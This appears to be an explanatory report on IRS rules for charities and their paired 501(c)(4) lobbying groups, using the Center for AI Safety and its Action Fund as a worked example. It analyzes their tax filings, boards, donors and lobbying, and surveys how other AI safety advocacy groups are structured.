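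Outside the safe harbor, the IRS weighs all the circumstances. In Treasury's example, an organization gives a one-sided report to 50 people and two months later mails it to 10,000 with a letter urging them to write to their senators. Both the report and the letter are grassroots lobbying. If an unrelated group had sent the mailing, the IRS would have needed clear and convincing evidence of a lobbying purpose, including evidence that the two organizations had cooperated or colluded. That standard doesn't protect a charity when a related (c)(4) sends the mailing, so the charity should publish the report widely first and keep the original research proposal and a record of who received copies.

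A charity can also trigger the subsequent-use rule by accident. Mattison (2022), in *Influencing Public Policy in the Digital Age*, warns that the IRS would probably treat a senator's social media handle as contact information. A charity's post that the Senate should pass the chip bill is not lobbying by itself, but it probably becomes lobbying if it tags a senator. If the tagged post also links to the report, the report's cost could fall under the rule. Mattison adds that linking to a page with a form for contacting legislators may also count as encouragement, so the charity should be careful about linking the report to the (c)(4)'s "write to your senator" page.

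### Material made for the (c)(4)

Bolder Advocacy advises charities not to create a report, fact sheet or set of talking points solely for a (c)(4). The charity needs its own permissible reason for the work. If it has one and makes the result public, the (c)(4) may use it.

The chip report meets this test if the charity wants to inform engineers and export officials regardless of whether the bill passes. A two-page list of answers to senators' likely objections, written for the (c)(4)'s lobbyists, fails the test, so the (c)(4) should produce it and pay for any time the charity's researchers spend on it.

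When both organizations need the same document, Bolder Advocacy suggests putting both names on it and dividing the cost. For example, they might spend $10,000 on a short report summary that the charity would use for public education and the (c)(4) would use in meetings with legislators. If they expected to use it equally, each would pay $5,000. If the summary asked readers to call their senators, the charity's $5,000 would be grassroots lobbying.

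The (c)(4) can also buy space in the charity's publications. According to Schadler and Ratliff, a charity's magazine can carry articles about the (c)(4)'s grassroots campaigns without counting toward the charity's lobbying limit if the (c)(4) pays fair market value for its share of the magazine.

Election work calls for more caution. Schadler and Ratliff write that a charity may not let its (c)(4) use the charity's educational materials for partisan activity, and that the (c)(4) generally may not use voting records the charity has compiled. These limits are hard to reconcile with Bolder Advocacy's view that a (c)(4) may use what is public. The (c)(4) is probably safer citing a technical report than a table of senators' votes, because the report contains nothing about candidates. But if shared staff had planned an advertisement against a senator around the chip report before the charity finished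 it, the IRS would have reason to doubt the charity's purpose.

### Licensing a name

Paired organizations often have similar names, which helps the (c)(4) benefit from the charity's reputation. Schadler and Ratliff advise making the names distinguishable and avoiding identical acronyms. UT Law CLE notes that a charity's name, logo and goodwill can be valuable assets, so a charity that lends them to a new (c)(4) has arguably subsidized it. However, the IRS's nonbinding training text suggests that affiliates are allowed to have similar names.

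A license lets the charity control how the (c)(4) uses the charity's name. Under the sample agreement from Alliance for Justice, the charity keeps ownership of its trademarks and must approve their use in advance. The (c)(4) may use them only for the mission the agreement describes, must meet the charity's quality standards, and cannot transfer the license. Any goodwill the (c)(4) builds in the trademarks belongs to the charity. The agreement sets no separate fee for the license.

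The license lasts as long as the whole agreement, which either organization can end on 30 days' notice. If the (c)(4) abandoned AI safety for another cause, the charity could take its name back within a month, but only by also ending the terms on shared staff, office space and mailing lists. A separate license would let the charity withdraw only the name.

A fundraising letter can carry both organizations' names. Schadler and Ratliff recommend that it describe each organization's work separately. They advise against including the charity in an appeal for the (c)(4)'s election work, because the IRS checks whether a charity is lending its name or goodwill to activities it may not carry out itself.

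### Websites and links

A shared website may work well if the (c)(4) only lobbies and pays its share of the cost. If the (c)(4) endorses candidates, paying its share may not be enough to protect the charity.

The IRS reached that conclusion in a technical advice memorandum, a written ruling on one taxpayer's case, released in February 2009. Caplin & Drysdale's *IRS Articulates New Standards for Nonprofit Websites* (2009) describes a charity and its (c)(4) that shared an office and employees. After several years of technical trouble with the (c)(4)'s own website, they followed their web providers' advice and moved its pages to the charity's site. They also consulted a lawyer. The (c)(4)'s pages formed a separate section with its own logo and address, and some endorsed candidates. The (c)(4) reimbursed the charity for its share of the cost.

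But every page also carried the charity's banner, logo and copyright notice, and clicking "About Us" on a (c)(4) page led to a description of the charity. The charity said that its website operator required the banner. The IRS found the (c)(4)'s pages "virtually indistinguishable" from the rest of the site and treated the charity as having distributed the endorsements.

Caplin & Drysdale objected that the IRS had applied a subjective "look and feel" test. In *Regan*, the Supreme Court was concerned with whether the charity subsidized its affiliate, and here the affiliate had paid. Marcus Owens, a lawyer at the firm and a former head of the IRS's tax-exempt division, called the position "sweeping" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Says Charity's Web Site Crossed Lines*. He feared the same reasoning could end office sharing. That hasn't happened, and Schadler and Ratliff still treated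 office sharing as acceptable in 2024. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Shared Website Is Prohibited Political Intervention by 501(c)(3) Exempt Organization* (2009) drew a narrower lesson, advising charities to review how their web pages look.

The IRS had some support for its view. The campaign ban covers publishing statements about candidates, and a charity can publish a statement that someone else pays for. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007–41*, a university president endorses a candidate in his column in the alumni newsletter and pays for the column himself. The university has still intervened in the campaign because the newsletter is its official publication. The website case was less clear because the pages also displayed the (c)(4)'s logo. A (c)(4) that endorses candidates can avoid the dispute by running its own website at a separate address.

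The charity can then link to that site, but it is responsible for its links as well as its own pages. Under the 2007 ruling, the IRS considers the context of a link, whether it serves an exempt purpose, whether the charity includes all candidates, and how directly the link leads to campaign material. In one example, a hospital links to a newspaper article praising its treatment program. The newspaper endorses candidates elsewhere on its site, but the hospital's link does not count as campaign intervention. The IRS suggests that charities monitor linked pages, since their content can change.

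The IRS has been more lenient about links within a pair. In *Political Campaign Activity on the Internet* (July 2008), Ramirez, who directed the agency's examinations of exempt organizations, told agents not to pursue cases "at this time" over a link from a charity's website to the home page of its related (c)(4). She cited Justice Blackmun's concurrence in *Regan*, and also considered the number of clicks between the charity's site and the campaign material significant.

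The chip report could therefore link to the (c)(4)'s home page with a neutral label. A link reading "see our endorsed candidates" would be much riskier, as would a link straight to the endorsements. Mattison notes that it is unclear how long the 2008 policy will last, or whether it covers a home page that itself lists endorsements. He suggests a pop-up notice telling visitors they are entering a separate organization's site.

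### Mailing lists

The charity's supporters are the most obvious audience for the (c)(4)'s email about the chip bill, but the (c)(4) must pay to reach them. Schadler and Ratliff say the charity may rent its list to the (c)(4) at fair market value or exchange names for others of equal value. In their example, a charity charges outsiders $75 per thousand names, so its (c)(4) can pay the same. At that rate, renting 40,000 names for one mailing would cost the (c)(4) $3,000. Courts have treated list rental income as royalties, which are exempt from the tax on unrelated business income.

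The (c)(4) may use the charity's mailing list for free for any purpose the charity could support itself, such as distributing a study that involves no lobbying. It can also give its own list to the charity, as long as there is no understanding that the charity will use it for partisan purposes.

Under the Alliance for Justice sample agreement, the charity makes its full list available at once, and the (c)(4) shares new names as it gathers them. If after two years the (c)(4) has supplied fewer names than it received, it pays the charity fair market value for the shortfall. A (c)(4) that received 40,000 names and supplied 25,000 would owe the value of 15,000. Until the (c)(4) pays, the charity has in effect lent it the difference without interest, so a cautious pair could settle the balance every year.

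Paying the charity a fair price for its mailing list may not be enough if the (c)(4) uses the list in elections. UT Law CLE asks whether a charity still subsidizes its affiliate by renting it a list that other organizations cannot rent. In the 2007 ruling, a theater rents its mailing list to one candidate at a normal price and refuses the others, which the IRS treats as campaign intervention. A charity that already rents its list to outsiders on standard terms is in a better position to rent it to its (c)(4).

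### Speaking for both organizations

The charity's policy director may also be the (c)(4)'s president, so legislators and reporters need to know which organization the director is speaking for. Alliance for Justice recommends making roles clear in each communication. When the director sends the chip report to a Senate aide as research, the email can come from the charity's account, signed "Policy Director". A request to vote for the bill should come from the (c)(4)'s account, signed "President", because it would look like direct lobbying by the charity if it came from the charity's account. UT Law CLE says joint business cards sometimes make sense for shared staff, but a card with two titles doesn't show which one applies at a particular meeting.

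Before a press interview about the report, the director can tell the reporter, "I'm speaking today for the charity." If the reporter asks which Senate candidate has the better chip policy, the director should decline to answer rather than switch titles mid-interview. The (c)(4) can issue any endorsement later in its own press release. Some reporters will still attribute the endorsement to the better-known charity, so the release should give the (c)(4)'s full name and the charity should be ready to ask for corrections.

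Staff may also support candidates as private citizens. In the 2007 ruling, a hospital's chief executive appears in a candidate's newspaper advertisement, with his title given "for identification purposes only". The hospital has not intervened, because the campaign paid for the advertisement and he was acting personally. But when a charity's chairman uses one of its official meetings to urge people to vote for a candidate, the charity has intervened. Both examples concern people speaking for themselves, but they suggest that the director should not announce the (c)(4)'s endorsements at the charity's events or in its publications.

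Posts on personal social media accounts can also raise the question of whether someone is speaking for a charity. *Political Activities and Nonprofit Board Members Employees Volunteers* (Pro Bono Partnership of Atlanta, 2026) gives the example of a charity's volunteer coordinator who often promotes its events on his own Instagram page and then posts support for a candidate there. This is unlikely to cause trouble for the charity, since the page is not an official channel and few people would see him as its spokesperson. The risk is greater for a policy director whom reporters regularly quote, because people are more likely to think the director is speaking for the charity.

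Schadler and Ratliff think a pair could probably share an official social media account that the charity runs, if the (c)(4) pays its share and never posts about candidates. If the (c)(4) does post about candidates, they prefer separate accounts or a single account that the (c)(4) runs with its own resources. The (c)(4) can post the charity's research on that single account, but the charity then has no following of its own. With separate accounts, the charity may share the (c)(4)'s posts if they are educational and clearly nonpartisan, according to Nonprofit VOTE's *Using Social Media to Promote Voting* (2024).

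An employee who manages both organizations' accounts might mistakenly post an endorsement from the charity's account. Mattison advises the charity to remove the post and retrain its staff. Removing it doesn't undo the violation, but it helps show the IRS that the charity never authorized the endorsement.

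## The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco charity, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is its paired 501(c)(4). Outsiders can partly trace the money and boards of both through public filings. The charity, which dates from April 2022, does research and field-building (drawing more people into AI safety work). The Action Fund, which dates from July 2023, lobbies Congress and co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models.

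### How the two divide the work

The Center for AI Safety's terms of use, published with its *Privacy Policy*, describe it as a 501(c)(3) that reduces "societal-scale risks" from AI through safety research, building the research community and promoting safety standards. In its first year it ran a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a contest in detecting hidden flaws in AI models, and a fellowship for philosophers, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes nonprofit returns. By 2024 it was also building tests for AI models. Its newsletter *AISN #45*, which reviews that year, reports that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes used one of these tests, HarmBench, to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

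On its website, the CAIS Action Fund calls itself a "nonpartisan advocacy organization" for policies that maintain US leadership in AI and protect against AI-related threats to national security. On its tax returns, its stated mission is to promote federal and state policies that reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, which is closer to the charity's mission. The website's version suits members of Congress who worry about China. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include more federal investment in chipmaking, on the grounds that American AI depends almost entirely on factories in Taiwan. The fund also backs a federal bill to require location verification for AI chips. Its statement, *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act*, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024.

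Dan Hendrycks founded the charity and was its executive director in 2024. He is also the Action Fund's president, an unpaid post that took five hours a week in 2024. The charity has since hired a chief operating officer, Josué Estrada, to guide its work in "research, policy, and field-building". Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff, runs the Action Fund day to day and is the only person on its *Action Fund Team* page.

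The charity wrote in its newsletter that "we launched the CAIS Action Fund" in 2024, although the Action Fund had an IRS letter confirming its (c)(4) status and a federal lobbying registration by September 2023. The charity was probably referring to the public launch, since the newsletter also describes a launch event in Washington. The newsletter lists the Action Fund's work on SB 1047 and on congressional funding for AI safety among the charity's own achievements for the year. Combining their work this way is fairly harmless for a pair that only lobbies, but if the (c)(4) endorsed candidates, the same "we" could make the endorsements look like the charity's.

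The Action Fund's policy draws heavily on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Krovi calls it "a call to action" in the Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. The Action Fund's advice to the White House rested on three pillars taken from the paper, according to its *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. Relying on the paper is a much easier case than relying on talking points written for lobbyists, because the charity published the paper for anyone to read. The advice to the White House answered a public request for comments on executive policy, so the charity could probably have sent it without using any of its lobbying allowance.

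### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, the early text would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and required AI developers to undergo annual compliance checks, report safety incidents and be able to shut their models down fully. The Action Fund was one of the bill's three outside sponsors. When the state Senate passed the bill in May, Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, praised its "clear, predictable, common sense legal standards". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

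The charity had limited room to sponsor the bill itself. Its 2024 budget was about $7.2 million, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. With a 501(h) election, it could have spent about $510,000 on lobbying that year, including at most $127,500 on grassroots lobbying. The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237 in the same year, which would have used up nearly all of the charity's allowance even without counting Krovi's or Calvin's time.

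### The Action Fund's 2024 return

Siviq, another site that republishes nonprofit returns, has the raw data from the Action Fund's 2024 Form 990 but lists no later return. The Action Fund signed that form on November 17, 2025, the last day allowed with the usual six-month extension. On the same timetable, its 2025 return was due on November 16, 2026, and new returns can take months to appear online.

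The safest way to find either organization is by its tax number, which is 93-2442608 for the Action Fund and 88-1751310 for the charity. Searching by name is less reliable because Intellispect lists the charity as "Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc", while other sites use "Center for AI Safety Inc". InfluenceWatch wrote in mid-2024 that the charity's registration with the IRS was "not clear", but Impala lists it as tax-exempt and eligible to receive tax-deductible gifts.

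| | Action Fund, 2023 | Action Fund, 2024 | Charity, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 | about $10.2 million |
| Spending | $139,139 | $2,394,762 | about $7.2 million |
| Assets at year end | $607,985 | $1,890,527 | about $12.6 million |

The figure for the charity's assets comes from Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which also lists its total expenses as $0. The $0 must be a gap in Lucido's data, and it is a good reason to check any summary site against the tax return itself.

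Nearly all of the Action Fund's 2024 revenue came from contributions, which totaled $3,532,366. The other $44,787 was investment income. The growth since 2023 looks large partly because the first return covers less than six months. The Action Fund spent $1.18 million less than it raised in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $1.76 million, enough for almost nine months at that year's rate of spending. A (c)(4) that lobbies on bills has reason to hold such a reserve, since it can't predict when a legislature will act.

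The Action Fund reported four employees on its Form 990, but the form counts everyone employed at any point in the year, so it may never have had four at once. Krovi received $293,975 including benefits, and Calvin $132,280. Both worked full time for the Action Fund, which paid them directly. A common alternative is for the charity to employ everyone and bill the (c)(4).

**Outside services.** The Action Fund spent far more on outside services than on its own staff:

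| Fees | Amount | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | $501,237 | 21% |
| Legal | $476,914 | 20% |
| Other services | $765,098 | 32% |

The lobbying line covers only payments to outside lobbyists, not all of the Action Fund's lobbying costs. If Krovi spent a morning asking senators to support a bill, the cost would be in the salary lines. The lobbying line also combines all levels of government, so it doesn't show how much the Action Fund spent on SB 1047 and how much on Congress.

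The Action Fund assigned $454,641 of the legal fees to its programs and $22,273 to management, so the lawyers seem to have worked mostly on policy, perhaps by drafting or analyzing legislation. The largest line is for other services, but Siviq's data don't show what the Action Fund bought.

Filers of Form 990 must also report how many independent contractors received more than $100,000, and the Action Fund reported zero. If that is correct, it must have divided $1.74 million in fees among at least 18 contractors. But the fees and the count may follow different accounting rules, since the Action Fund records expenses when it incurs them, not when it pays them. Either way, the return doesn't name the lobbying or law firms it hired.

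The Action Fund reported no campaign activity. If it had supported candidates, it could have owed tax on some or all of its $44,787 in investment income.

The Action Fund's audited accounts include $98,798 of donated services or use of facilities. Form 990 excludes such gifts from revenue and expenses, so they appear only on Schedule D, where the filer reconciles the return with its audit. The schedule doesn't name the donor, which might have been a law firm working for free, a landlord or the Center for AI Safety.

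Even if the charity donated the full $98,798, that would not by itself be improper. At worst, the counting rule for transfers would treat all of it as grassroots lobbying by the charity. That would be within the $127,500 the charity could have spent on such lobbying under the 501(h) election, provided its other grassroots lobbying did not exceed the difference.

### A two-person board

At the end of 2024 the Action Fund had two voting directors, one of whom it described as independent. The return lists three people, Krovi, Calvin and Hendrycks. The Action Fund reported paying its officers, directors and key employees $293,975, which is exactly what Krovi received, so it must have treated Calvin as an ordinary employee. The directors must therefore have been Krovi and Hendrycks, and Hendrycks must be the independent one because the Action Fund pays Krovi.

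The Action Fund treats Hendrycks, who heads the charity, as an independent director, but Form 990 uses the word narrowly. Roughly, a director is independent if neither the filer nor a related organization employs him and he has no significant business dealings with them. If the charity counted as a related organization, Hendrycks would be disqualified by his job as its executive director, which paid about $321,000 in 2024 by Lucido's figures. Treating him as independent is consistent with the Action Fund's position that it has no related organizations, but it isn't evidence that he has no ties to the charity.

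According to the 2023 return, as Intellispect reproduces it, the board then also included Bri Treece, the secretary, and Kelsey Lawler, the treasurer, whom Anthony Barrett replaced that December. Form 990 is supposed to list everyone who served as a director during the year. The 2024 return lists neither Treece nor Barrett, so they seem to have left the board by the start of January 2024, weeks after Barrett joined it.

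Hendrycks is one of two directors, so he can block a decision but can't make one without Krovi. He therefore lacks the majority that would make the two organizations related.

### "No" to a related organization, "yes" to a consolidated audit

On its Form 990, the Action Fund answered "no" when asked whether it was related to any other organization, tax-exempt or taxable. It also reported that it was not audited separately but as part of consolidated financial statements, which combine the accounts of two or more organizations. These answers appear to conflict, because organizations usually consolidate their accounts when one controls the other. The return doesn't name any other organization in the consolidated statements, though the charity is the obvious candidate.

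The Action Fund's answer of "no" is consistent with what is known about its board. The Action Fund also reported that nobody outside its board could elect or appoint a director. The answer would be harder to explain if Krovi were also an employee or agent of the charity, or if the same people controlled both boards, but nothing in the return suggests either.

The charity and the Action Fund could correctly be treated as consolidated in the audit and unrelated on Form 990, because accountants and the IRS define control differently. Under US accounting rules, a nonprofit may consolidate another if it has an economic interest in it and controls it by means other than a board majority, such as a contract. An agreement that gave the charity a say over the Action Fund's budget and a claim on its assets might be enough.

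The change in the board suggests another explanation. If people from the charity held most of the Action Fund's seats in 2023, the two organizations were related that year, but they would not have been related for 2024 if the board shrank before January 1. The auditors might have kept a consolidated format from the year before, though they would still have needed an accounting reason.

The figures suggest that the auditors may have examined the Action Fund alone and that whoever prepared the return ticked the wrong box. The Action Fund's Schedule D lists total revenue of $3,675,951 in the audited statements. Subtracting $98,798 of donated services leaves $3,577,153, the revenue on its Form 990. Accounts that combined the Action Fund with the charity would show revenue of more than $13 million. The schedule also quotes a tax note that describes a single "Corporation", exempt under section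 501(c)(4), and doesn't mention a charity. But consolidated statements often include a separate column for each organization, so the preparer could have copied the Action Fund's column and the part of the note that applied to it.

A box ticked by mistake seems at least as likely as a consolidated audit, but the return doesn't show which explanation is correct. None of these explanations requires either organization to have broken the rules on separateness. Closely linked organizations often consolidate their accounts.

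Two other documents could resolve the puzzle. On its own 2024 return, the charity had to answer the same question and, if it answered "yes", list the Action Fund on Schedule R. Its audited accounts, which California requires charities with at least $2 million in annual revenue to make available to the public, would show whether it had consolidated the Action Fund.

### What connects the two on paper

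The charity's revenue and spending are each about three times the Action Fund's. Hendrycks is the clearest link between the two organizations. The charity's 2022 return lists Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang and Rune Kvist as directors, and only Hendrycks also appears on either of the Action Fund's returns. The comparison is imperfect because the charity's board may have changed after 2022.

Addresses are weaker evidence. The Action Fund gives its address as Suite 1501, 555 Montgomery Street, San Francisco. A 2024 Cause IQ profile lists the charity on the tenth floor of 505 Montgomery Street, but that address may be old. The Action Fund spent $17,540 on its premises in 2024, or about $1,460 a month. That is low for an office in the city's financial district, and could mean it rented a few desks from another tenant or had some of its space for free.

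The Action Fund listed the charity's website as its own on its tax return, although the Action Fund's pages have a separate address within the charity's domain. Its home page identifies it as a 501(c)(4). This design is safer than the shared site that the IRS objected to in 2009, and the Action Fund wasn't publishing candidate endorsements.

The charity's terms of use forbid using its logos or trademarks without written permission, so two careful organizations would have a license for the Action Fund's use of the name. The charity also says it doesn't sell or exchange the names of its website's users and subscribers. If that policy applies to the Action Fund, the (c)(4) can't rent the charity's mailing list and has to build its own.

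Payments between the charity and the Action Fund are difficult to trace. The Action Fund reported no contributions from related organizations in 2023, but if it didn't consider the charity related, it would have reported any grant from the charity under all other contributions, along with gifts from individuals. The charity's returns are a better place to look, because Schedule I lists its grants of more than $5,000 to other US organizations. The Action Fund made no grants in 2024, but it could still have paid the charity for staff time or office space and included those payments in its fees and occupancy costs.

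Any estimate of the pair's spending should also include the charity's own lobbying. The charity paid no lobbying fees in 2022, before the Action Fund existed. By 2024 it had a policy lead earning about $213,000, according to Lucido, but little of that person's work might count as lobbying. Charities report their lobbying on Schedule C of Form 990, and those that have made the 501(h) election report direct and grassroots lobbying separately.

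Some websites label both organizations "independent". On Intellispect, this means only that an organization doesn't belong to a larger national or regional group, so two organizations that share a president can both have the label.

### Who pays for each

The charity relies on private foundations and donor-advised funds, the kinds of donors that find it hardest to fund a (c)(4). Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants to the charity in 2023 and 2024, including $9.2 million from Good Ventures, a private foundation. Another $2.5 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $216,000 from Vanguard Charitable, both of which sponsor donor-advised funds. The OpenAI Foundation gave $333,333.

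The public version of the Action Fund's return omits donors' names, so this information has to come from the donors. The largest known donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program that supports AI safety work. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc* records $1.6 million from Tallinn in the program's 2024 round. If the Action Fund counted all of that as 2024 revenue, it made up 45 percent of the year's contributions.

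It is less clear which organization received a further $1 million from Tallinn in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* lists the Action Fund as the recipient, but the evidence on the same page names the charity. The site marks the grant as confirmed because an automated check matched the amount and the grantee's name, but "Center for AI Safety" could refer to either organization. If the money went to the Action Fund, Tallinn could have supplied nearly three-quarters of its 2024 contributions.

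The program's 2025 recommendations are clearer. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* lists $772,000 for the Action Fund and $289,000 for the charity. The program can support either type of organization, and it recommended most of this money for the 501(c)(4), the type with fewer other funding sources.

### Federal lobbying totals

Groups that lobby Congress file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which are more current than tax returns. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* reports that the Action Fund spent about $420,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, $310,000 directly and $110,000 through the law firm Michael Best. The site's check marked the figure "unverifiable" because the site's link to the official database led only to a search form.

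The $420,000 may also count some money twice. An organization with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its reported expenses, and each firm reports the same payment as income. If the Action Fund followed that rule, the correct total is $310,000, which already includes Michael Best's $110,000. The total can be checked in the official database by adding up the Action Fund's four quarterly reports for the year and leaving out the firm's.

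The official total is approximate because lobbyists round each quarter's figure to the nearest $10,000, as ProPublica explains, so a year's total can be off by as much as $20,000. Filers also choose among three accounting methods, which are listed on a report by another advocacy group, The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026). One method uses the lobbying law's definitions, and the other two use tax code definitions, which can include state and grassroots lobbying. The 2025 figure therefore can't be compared directly with the $501,237 in lobbying fees on the 2024 tax return, which include lobbying in California as well as Congress but exclude spending on the Action Fund's own staff.

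## How other AI safety groups are arranged

Paired organizations are more common in AI safety than they first appear to be. Donors usually describe Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the AI Policy Network as 501(c)(4)s, but each has a sister 501(c)(3). The Center for AI Policy was trying to add one when it ran out of money in 2025.

The table shows each group's legal form as of December 5, 2026. "Reported" means that the status comes from journalists or donors, not from the group's own publications or tax return. A group's activities don't prove its legal form, since a charity may lobby within limits and a (c)(4) may publish research.

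| Group | Charity | (c)(4) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and AI Policy Network | AI Policy Institute | AI Policy Network | Their own appeals to donors, 2025 and 2026 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Center for Responsible Innovation | Americans for Responsible Innovation | The charity's website, undated |
| Humans in Control | Yes | Yes, apparently named Humans in Control Action | Its own announcement, 2026 |
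| Transparency Coalition | Yes | Transparency Coalition Action Fund | Its website, undated |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Reported; probably Future of Life Action and Research | Charity: audited accounts for 2025 |
| Humans First | Reported | Reported, as Humans First Action | Donors' accounts, 2026 |
| Center for AI Policy | None; planned in 2025 | Yes, mostly inactive | Its website, after June 2025 |
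| Public First Action | None known | Reported | Press, June 2026 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Reported | None known | Donors' accounts, 2026 |
| Palisade Research | Reported | None known | Donors' accounts, 2026 |
| PauseAI US | Reported | None known | Donors' accounts, 2026 |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Not established | Not established | A body with "Action" added to the name files lobbying reports |
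| Encode | Not established | Reported | Donors' accounts, 2025 |
| Secure AI Project | Not established | Not established | Press calls it a "nonprofit", 2026 |

### Pairs that separate research from lobbying

The AI Policy Network, a 501(c)(4), lobbies Congress to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The AI Policy Institute, a 501(c)(3) charity, polls Americans about AI and educates officials and journalists. Daniel Colson is executive director of both, and Mark Beall, Daniel Eth and Jeffrey Starr hold senior posts at both. *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, Starr's 2025 appeal for donations, says the charity supports the (c)(4)'s efforts but doesn't explain how. The (c)(4)'s lobbyists can quote the charity's published polls for free, but the (c)(4) would have to pay for any staff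 it borrowed.

Some of the pair's work could belong to either organization. Starr reported that the (c)(4) held more than two dozen private events, typically dinners, with key members of Congress in a year. A charity could host the same dinners, and they wouldn't count as lobbying if the conversation stayed general. The charity's appeal on Manifund, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, lists Beall's testimony to Congress among the charity's achievements. Beall is president of the charity and also directs the (c)(4)'s dealings with Congress, so he has to make clear at each appearance which organization he represents.

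The two organizations have the same leaders and cause but raise money differently. In 2025 the (c)(4) needed $1.17 million. When Starr wrote, it had received $629,000 over the previous 12 months and had pledges for another $125,000, all from individuals. The charity spent $1.12 million that year, but its 2026 budget was $3.87 million. It had raised about $2.3 million in the 12 months before its appeal, including $1.635 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The figures cover different periods, so growing interest in AI may explain some of the difference.

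Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a (c)(4), appears to have been founded before its sister charity, the reverse of the order at the Center for AI Safety. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* says that former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded the group in late 2023. The charity's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* tells donors that their gifts may be deductible "upon IRS approval", which suggests that the charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, is newer. ARI handles lobbying and political activities, while the charity handles policy research, education and what it calls "issue promotion". The two may share resources under a formal legal agreement.

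Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is one of the larger groups in the field, with revenue of $5.2 million in 2024 (Lucidodata, *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*). In October 2024 it reported $230,000 in federal lobbying expenses, presumably for the third quarter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). By comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund probably spent $310,000 on lobbying in all of 2025. Eevee (2025), in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, quotes an assessment that Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, made large grants for both ARI's (c)(4) and its charitable work.

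Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* reports that in September 2026 ARI started a branch to work on AI bills in all 50 states. This work suits the (c)(4) because the branch will look for new bills and advise the legislators who write them, and much of that advice would count as lobbying if a charity gave it.

The Transparency Coalition, which works on the data that companies use to train AI, divides work between its charity and its Action Fund in a riskier way. The charity pays for education and "advocacy", and the Action Fund pays for state lobbying. But the coalition's *Support us* describes testimony that "opens minds and turns votes" as part of the charity's work. Testimony meant to win votes for a bill will usually count toward the charity's lobbying limit.

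The Future of Life Institute is much larger than any of these groups and mostly makes grants. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to its *Financial Statements*. The $1 million lobbying cap under the 501(h) election is about 2 percent of that spending, so a (c)(4) would be useful to it.

Donors say the institute has its own (c)(4), which is probably Future of Life Action and Research. The accounts list that group as a related organization but don't give its tax status or describe its work. Its board includes the institute's executive director, and the two organizations have a cost-sharing agreement. The institute had paid some of the group's payroll or other costs and was still owed $2,883 at the end of 2025. This is only a year-end balance, so they could have shared far more during the year and settled most of it before the year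 ended.

The same accounts show that a single donor supplied 99 percent of the institute's revenue in 2025. The institute still avoids private foundation status because it qualifies under section 509(a)(3) of the tax code, which covers organizations that support other public charities and doesn't require them to show broad public support of their own. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows that gifts to the institute are deductible.

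### Pairs that organize voters

Humans in Control wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director in August. The group describes itself as a "hybrid" with one executive director, and it doesn't distinguish between the staff of its charity and its (c)(4). The charity pays for public education, community presentations, local chapters, and recruiting and training volunteers. The (c)(4) pays for "candidate-facing work" that the charity can't legally fund. Supporters can donate separately to Humans in Control Action, which is apparently the (c)(4).

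In theory, this division is cautious. The (c)(4) will send volunteers to campaign events to ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI. A charity could probably organize some even-handed questioning, but leaving it to the (c)(4) avoids arguments about whether a question favored a candidate.

It is harder to decide which organization should pay for the training. The group is recruiting in states likely to vote early in the 2028 primaries, and it expects work with candidates to become more central as the campaigns develop. A (c)(3) charity can teach people to explain AI risks and lead a team, even if they later use those skills in politics. But if a session in late 2027 mainly prepared volunteers to confront candidates in Iowa, the (c)(4) should pay for it. The group will therefore need to review how it divides training costs as the election approaches.

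Much less is public about how Humans First divides its work. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two people from the Center for AI Safety, managing director Oliver Zhang and special projects associate Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organization that became Humans First. They did so in California in January 2026. It launched publicly in March with separate coalitions for the left and the right. A month later it became a conservative organization, chaired by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, and began to spin off the left coalition. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer explains that the left and right "operate in completely different ways".

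Donors describe Humans First Action as a (c)(4) with a sister charity. Press accounts treat the two as one organization, so it isn't clear which of them employs Kremer, organizes protests against data centers or meets members of Congress. It also isn't clear how much their boards overlap.

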